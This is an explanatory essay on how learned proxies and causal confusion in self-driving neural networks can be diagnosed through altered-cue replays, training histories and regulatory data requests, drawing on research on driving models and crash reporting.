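Suppose a network treats clear pavement between two posts as an open entrance, and its cars meet 100,000 entrances a year in each of two cities. In the first city, one entrance in 10,000 has a chain across it, and half of the encounters with a chain end in a reportable collision, which produces 5 reports a year. In the second city, one entrance in 100 has a chain, and the same network produces 500 reports. The network relies on the pavement equally in both cities, so the number of reports mostly reflects how often people hang chains. A company that tested only in the first city for a year would have 99,990 encounters with no chain and very little warning about the second city.

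The reports also make the cue look less reliable than it is. The pavement was misleading in all five of the first city's reports, but it was a correct guide 99.99% of the time.

Recordings of human driving have a similar gap. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, searched the widely used research dataset nuScenes for moments when a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. They found only a handful of frames, because human drivers usually avoid that situation. A network can therefore do well on such a dataset without having to brake for an obstacle.

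### Two systems with the same reports

Even a complete set of failures wouldn't show whether training produced the rule that caused them. For example, suppose a parking barrier has a light that turns green when the next car may enter, and two companies build software to decide when to go.

The first company trains its software on 10,000 recordings of drivers who wait for the green light. Its very basic training method picks the single input that best predicts what the driver did. Glare makes the camera misread the light in 200 recordings, so the camera's reading predicts the driver's choice in the other 9,800. The position of the barrier arm predicts it in 9,990, failing only in the 10 recordings where the arm was still up from the previous vehicle. Training therefore selects the arm's position, which is a learned proxy for permission to enter.

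The second company's engineers skip the training and write "go if the arm is up".

Both systems now respond identically to every possible input. Any set of reports R is exactly as probable under one as under the other, so Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(R | trained) / P(R | hand-written) = odds before × 1

Even a million reports would not change the odds. Changing the cue in a test wouldn't help either, because both cars would respond in the same way.

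A third company's cars could produce the same reports even if their software ignores the arm. The engineers write the correct rule, "go if the light is green", but when a vehicle ahead hides the light, the software keeps the last color it detected. When one of these cars follows another vehicle through the barrier, it relies on an outdated green light.

| System | Follows a vehicle through on red | Arm up, light red, nobody ahead | Does the training history contain the rule? |
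|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, uses the arm | Goes | Goes | Yes |
| Hand-written, uses the arm | Goes | Goes | No |
| Hand-written, uses the light | Goes | Waits | No |

The crash reports would describe only the situation in the first column of results. A test with the arm up and nobody ahead would identify the third system, but only the development records could be used to tell the first two systems apart.

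Real networks seldom match a short written rule exactly, and sharp thresholds revealed the hand-written rule behind Tesla's rolling stops. But crash reports have so few fields that many different systems could produce the same entries. Fu and colleagues had this problem with California's disengagement reports. They classified the systems' incorrect outputs instead of the root causes, because finding the causes would have required detailed information about each car's hardware and software.

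The problem also affects the networks during training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that it is impossible in general to infer causes from observation alone.

### The company's wording and the software's age

Companies choose how their recall filings describe a cause, and outsiders can't check the description against the logs. This matters even when a company is honest. For example, the proportion of disengagements that Apple blamed on prediction changed, but this may have been because Apple gave its drivers new prompts. Even an engineer who can see in a log that the software classified a pedestrian as a bicycle may not know which feature of the scene led it to do so.

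Software updates add another difficulty because crashes on different versions may have different causes. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in 2025, and replaces its software every six weeks. A fault that causes one reportable crash per 10 million miles would then cause an average of 1.2 crashes per version. The Poisson formula used for the gates and chains gives only a 12% chance of three or more crashes on a given version. A fleet five times as large would average six crashes per version, though more frequent updates would lower that number. Norden and colleagues argue that safety tests have to keep up with development, which may mean running them daily. They also warn that repeating a fixed set of tests creates false confidence as engineers tune the software to pass them.

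### What direct tests find in driving models

Researchers with their own copy of a driving model can avoid most of these problems by changing an input and running the model again.

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the basic fault with a hypothetical car whose camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that imitates the driver can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the network brakes.

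The experiments used simpler control tasks and Atari games rather than this car. They added the previous action to the network's input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the network given this number predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings more accurately than the one without it, but played worse.

They also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions did better on held-out recordings than one that didn't. But when the two networks drove in the game, the one that received past positions covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions as the other.

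A network can score well by always repeating the driver's last action. Suppose a recording contains ten frames a second, and the driver starts or stops braking once every ten seconds. The network is then right in 99 frames out of 100, and wrong only in the frame where the braking changes. A network that relied on the view of the road and was right 97% of the time would score worse but be much safer. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this kind of copying the copycat problem.

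A similar problem, called the inertia problem, affects stopped cars. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) traces it to training recordings in which a car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still from one moment to the next. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the network learns a false link between low speed and not accelerating, so the car can stop and never start moving again. California's new records would list this as an immobilization with no stated cause.

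Researchers have proposed many remedies. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds a module that adjusts for the driving context during training. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or an expensive general one, in which an expert keeps correcting the network as it drives. It calls these problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning". It also cites the dissenting view that these networks fail because their own small errors take them into situations missing from the recordings, though both explanations can be true of the same car.

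### The car's own speed

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuScenes. The test was open-loop, meaning the planner never drives and the researchers only compare its path with the one a human took. One of the planners, Ego-MLP, had no camera input.

| Planner | Inputs | Average error over 1 to 3 seconds | Paths that hit a curb |
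|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion and a driving command | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | Cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD, without the car's own motion | Cameras | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | The car's own motion | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

The planner without cameras had the smallest error, largely because 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving. It was worse than UniAD at avoiding curbs, which the usual measures don't cover. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely but its planned path hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, the path became absurd.

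Newer models that combine images and language show a similar pattern. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the camera image from one such model, Impromptu-VLA. Its open-loop error rose by only 7.1%. In a closed-loop test, where the model drives in a simulator and its errors affect what happens next, its safety score fell by 14.6%. This suggests that open-loop tests understate how much the model uses its camera. But even in the closed-loop test, the camera made little difference to collisions. The model collided in 77% of these deliberately dangerous scenarios with the camera working and 79% without it. Heavily blurring the image cut the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing it did.

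Cercola and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a full grade 4 test. They studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane. In the scenes with the obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

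There are at least three possible reasons for a path like that, and the researchers tested each one:

- The model might not have registered the obstacle. But a simple statistical readout of its internal image data could tell the scenes with an obstacle from those without one almost perfectly.
- The model might have been unable to plan a stop. But when the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and pushed the path away from it, the share of bad paths fell to 14.5%. All of those that remained were at 8 metres, the shortest distance tested, where the car could run out of room to stop.
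- The information might have been present but had too little effect on the plan. This explanation survived. On recordings of real driving, removing the car's motion history changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

The model then drove in simulation behind a vehicle that stopped. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the vehicle in 13. When it was given the exact obstacle position, it hit none.

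In the original test's terms, the cue C is the car's recent speed and the target T is the obstacle. The plan changes a lot with C and only a little with T. Recent speed is probably a useful cue in recordings because human drivers have usually begun to slow by the time a hazard is close. This is grade 4 evidence with a "yes" for the trained part, although every hazard was simulated and the model responded slightly to the obstacle.

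### Route points and written reasoning

Other models follow their navigation too closely. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) examines models that receive points along the route, about 30 metres apart on average. The expert driver in the training data is a program that always drives through these points, so the models learn to steer toward the nearest one. This helps a car that has drifted out of its lane when the point is close, but when the point is around a corner, the car cuts the turn and can enter the opposing lane.

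Two years later, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found the same behavior in a stronger model. When the next route point was in an adjacent lane, the car steered hard towards it regardless of the traffic, and it did so even when the point lay inside an obstacle. Changing how the model received the point raised its driving score on long simulated routes from 34 to 41, and giving it three points instead of one raised the score to 42. These changes weakened the influence of the route point, a context-bound cue, which also made cars that had left the route less likely to return to it.

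Nguyen and colleagues also identify a way the teacher can create proxies. The teacher, an expert driver in the simulator, can brake for a pedestrian whom the student's cameras can't see, so the student has to link the braking to something else in the picture. When the teacher reacted only to what the student could also detect, the earlier model's score rose from 23 to 34.

The evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning does not reliably identify the cue it used. Cercola and colleagues rotated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from lengthwise to sideways. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the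 questions correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing, and four models did worse than chance. A model's score on these questions had no significant relation to the accuracy of its planned paths.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* tested small open models on videos recorded just before an accident. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed one model's decision 45.7% of the time, exactly as often as hiding an irrelevant object did. People changed their decisions mainly when the real cause was hidden. Training that model to reason about what could have prevented an accident made it more cautious even on videos without accidents, where it chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases, up from 25%. A company that quoted its model's explanation in a recall filing would therefore be offering weak evidence.

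### How far this carries over to robotaxis

The failure rates don't apply to commercial fleets. A fleet that hit more than half of the stopped vehicles it needed to brake for would quickly be taken off the road, and Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Companies also have far more data, and many add lidar, radar or a separate layer that checks each path.

The mechanism could well carry over, because companies also train networks to imitate recorded driving and give them the car's own motion as input. A checking layer may stop such a proxy from causing crashes without removing it, as the exact obstacle position did for Alpamayo. The proxy would then be visible only when the layer failed.

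*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Google and Waymo, is the best link between the laboratory and industry. Five people reviewed each of a set of recordings from Waymo's cars and marked every road user who could have influenced the car. One reviewer's mark was enough for a road user to count, yet on average only 13% did. The researchers deleted the others and ran several prediction models again. The error for a typical recording changed by 25% to 38% of its original value. Some forecasts got better and some got worse, but none should have changed much. Measured in distance, the change was small in most recordings but exceeded a metre in a few. In one, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car made.

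This shows that predictors trained on real fleet data can depend on irrelevant road users, but not that Waymo's cars do, since the models were research versions and Waymo has had four years to improve on them. More training data and random deletions during training both reduced the effect.

Norden and colleagues came closest to testing a product in use, because openpilot was already on more than 4,500 cars. They estimated one dangerous event per 1,250 simulated miles. Comma AI released openpilot's neural networks only as compiled files, so the researchers could run them but couldn't inspect how they worked. They measured risk and didn't change cues one at a time, though the same setup would have let them do so.

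### What a grade 4 investigation needs

An investigator would first need the sensor logs from before the crash, including camera, lidar and radar data. The logs must also record the car's own motion, its route and any messages from remote staff, since any of these can be the cue. A list of detected objects is enough to test a predictor that receives only objects, but not to test perception. The investigator would also need logs from uneventful encounters to see how often the cue is right.

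The next requirement is a replay on the software version that crashed. The unaltered recording has to reproduce the error, or the test is worthless. The investigator then changes one thing at a time. For the pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix, the two main suspicions were that the software followed the pickup's nose or treated it as an ordinary trailer. The following runs would separate them, with the pickup's motion the same in each:

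| Change to the recording | Forecast if the software follows the nose | Forecast if it assumes an ordinary trailer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Pickup turned to face forwards | Reverses | Stays the same |
| Tow truck removed | Stays the same | Changes |
| Pickup painted another color | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The last run is a control. If changing the color moves the forecast as much as the other edits do, the software is reacting to the editing itself. To test the second half of the definition, a further run should change the pickup's actual motion and leave the suspected cue as it was. Repeated runs of the unaltered recording would show how much the result varies by chance, a check that Cercola and colleagues made in their simulations.

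Edited images can look artificial. Cercola and colleagues also avoided this problem in their driving test by using a vehicle that was already in the recording and changing only whether it stopped.

A successful replay would identify the cue but not its origin, as in the parking barrier case. To find the origin, the investigator needs the failing component's training history: whether the company trained it, on which data, and in how many examples the cue and the target conflicted. In the Phoenix case, the investigator could start with the number of vehicles towed backwards in that data. The company could also retrain the component with more such examples, changing nothing else. If the error went away, the original training data would be the likely cause.

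Finally, the effect of each fix needs to be measured separately. Waymo changed both the software and the map after the utility pole crash, and either change could have prevented a similar crash.

### Why companies withhold this evidence

Companies mostly object to sharing data on grounds of trade secrecy, since sensor logs can reveal what a car can detect and a training set is expensive to build. Norden and colleagues designed their method with this objection in mind. The tester doesn't see inside the driving system and needs only one number from each simulated run, a measure of how dangerous it was. An altered-cue replay could work in much the same way, with the company running the software and the tester choosing the edits. As the researchers acknowledge, the protection is imperfect because each additional measurement reveals a little more about the design.

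Sealed-box testing can't reveal a part's training history, but a regulator could review that history in confidence and publish only whether the part was trained and on how many relevant examples. Disclosing whether a part was trained seems unlikely to help a competitor, and the published analysis of Cruise's crash in San Francisco already described the predictor as a deep-learning model.

Another objection is cost, and NHTSA accepted a version of this objection when it declined to collect data on near misses. The objection is weaker for a handful of serious cases a year, particularly as companies already run simulations after crashes. Video of bystanders raises a fair privacy concern, but an investigator can use the original and publish a blurred copy.

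A company's best argument against releasing fixes separately would be that partly repaired cars might hit someone. It can avoid that risk by installing every fix at once and testing each one separately in replay.

Current rules supply only parts of this evidence:

| Evidence | What current rules offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor logs | NHTSA and the NTSB can obtain them in an investigation, and California can demand video with tracking marks | Routine access, uneventful encounters and, usually, publication |
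| Altered-cue replay | NHTSA has asked Waymo for all related tests and simulations | A duty to run one |
| Training history | NHTSA has asked Tesla for details of the data behind its visibility detectors | A general requirement, and publication of the answers |
| A separate result for each fix | A Part 573 report describes the remedy as a whole | Any requirement to test the parts separately |

The proposals under discussion would not fill most of these gaps. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to publish crash narratives, which readers could use to find clusters and suspect a cue, but not to test one. NHTSA's plan to turn the Standing General Order into a regulation may expand what companies report, but a longer crash form would still cover only what happened on the road. NHTSA's letters to companies are the most promising route, because the agency already uses them to request simulations and training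 data. But a request for existing simulations will produce a replay with the cue altered only if the company has already run one.
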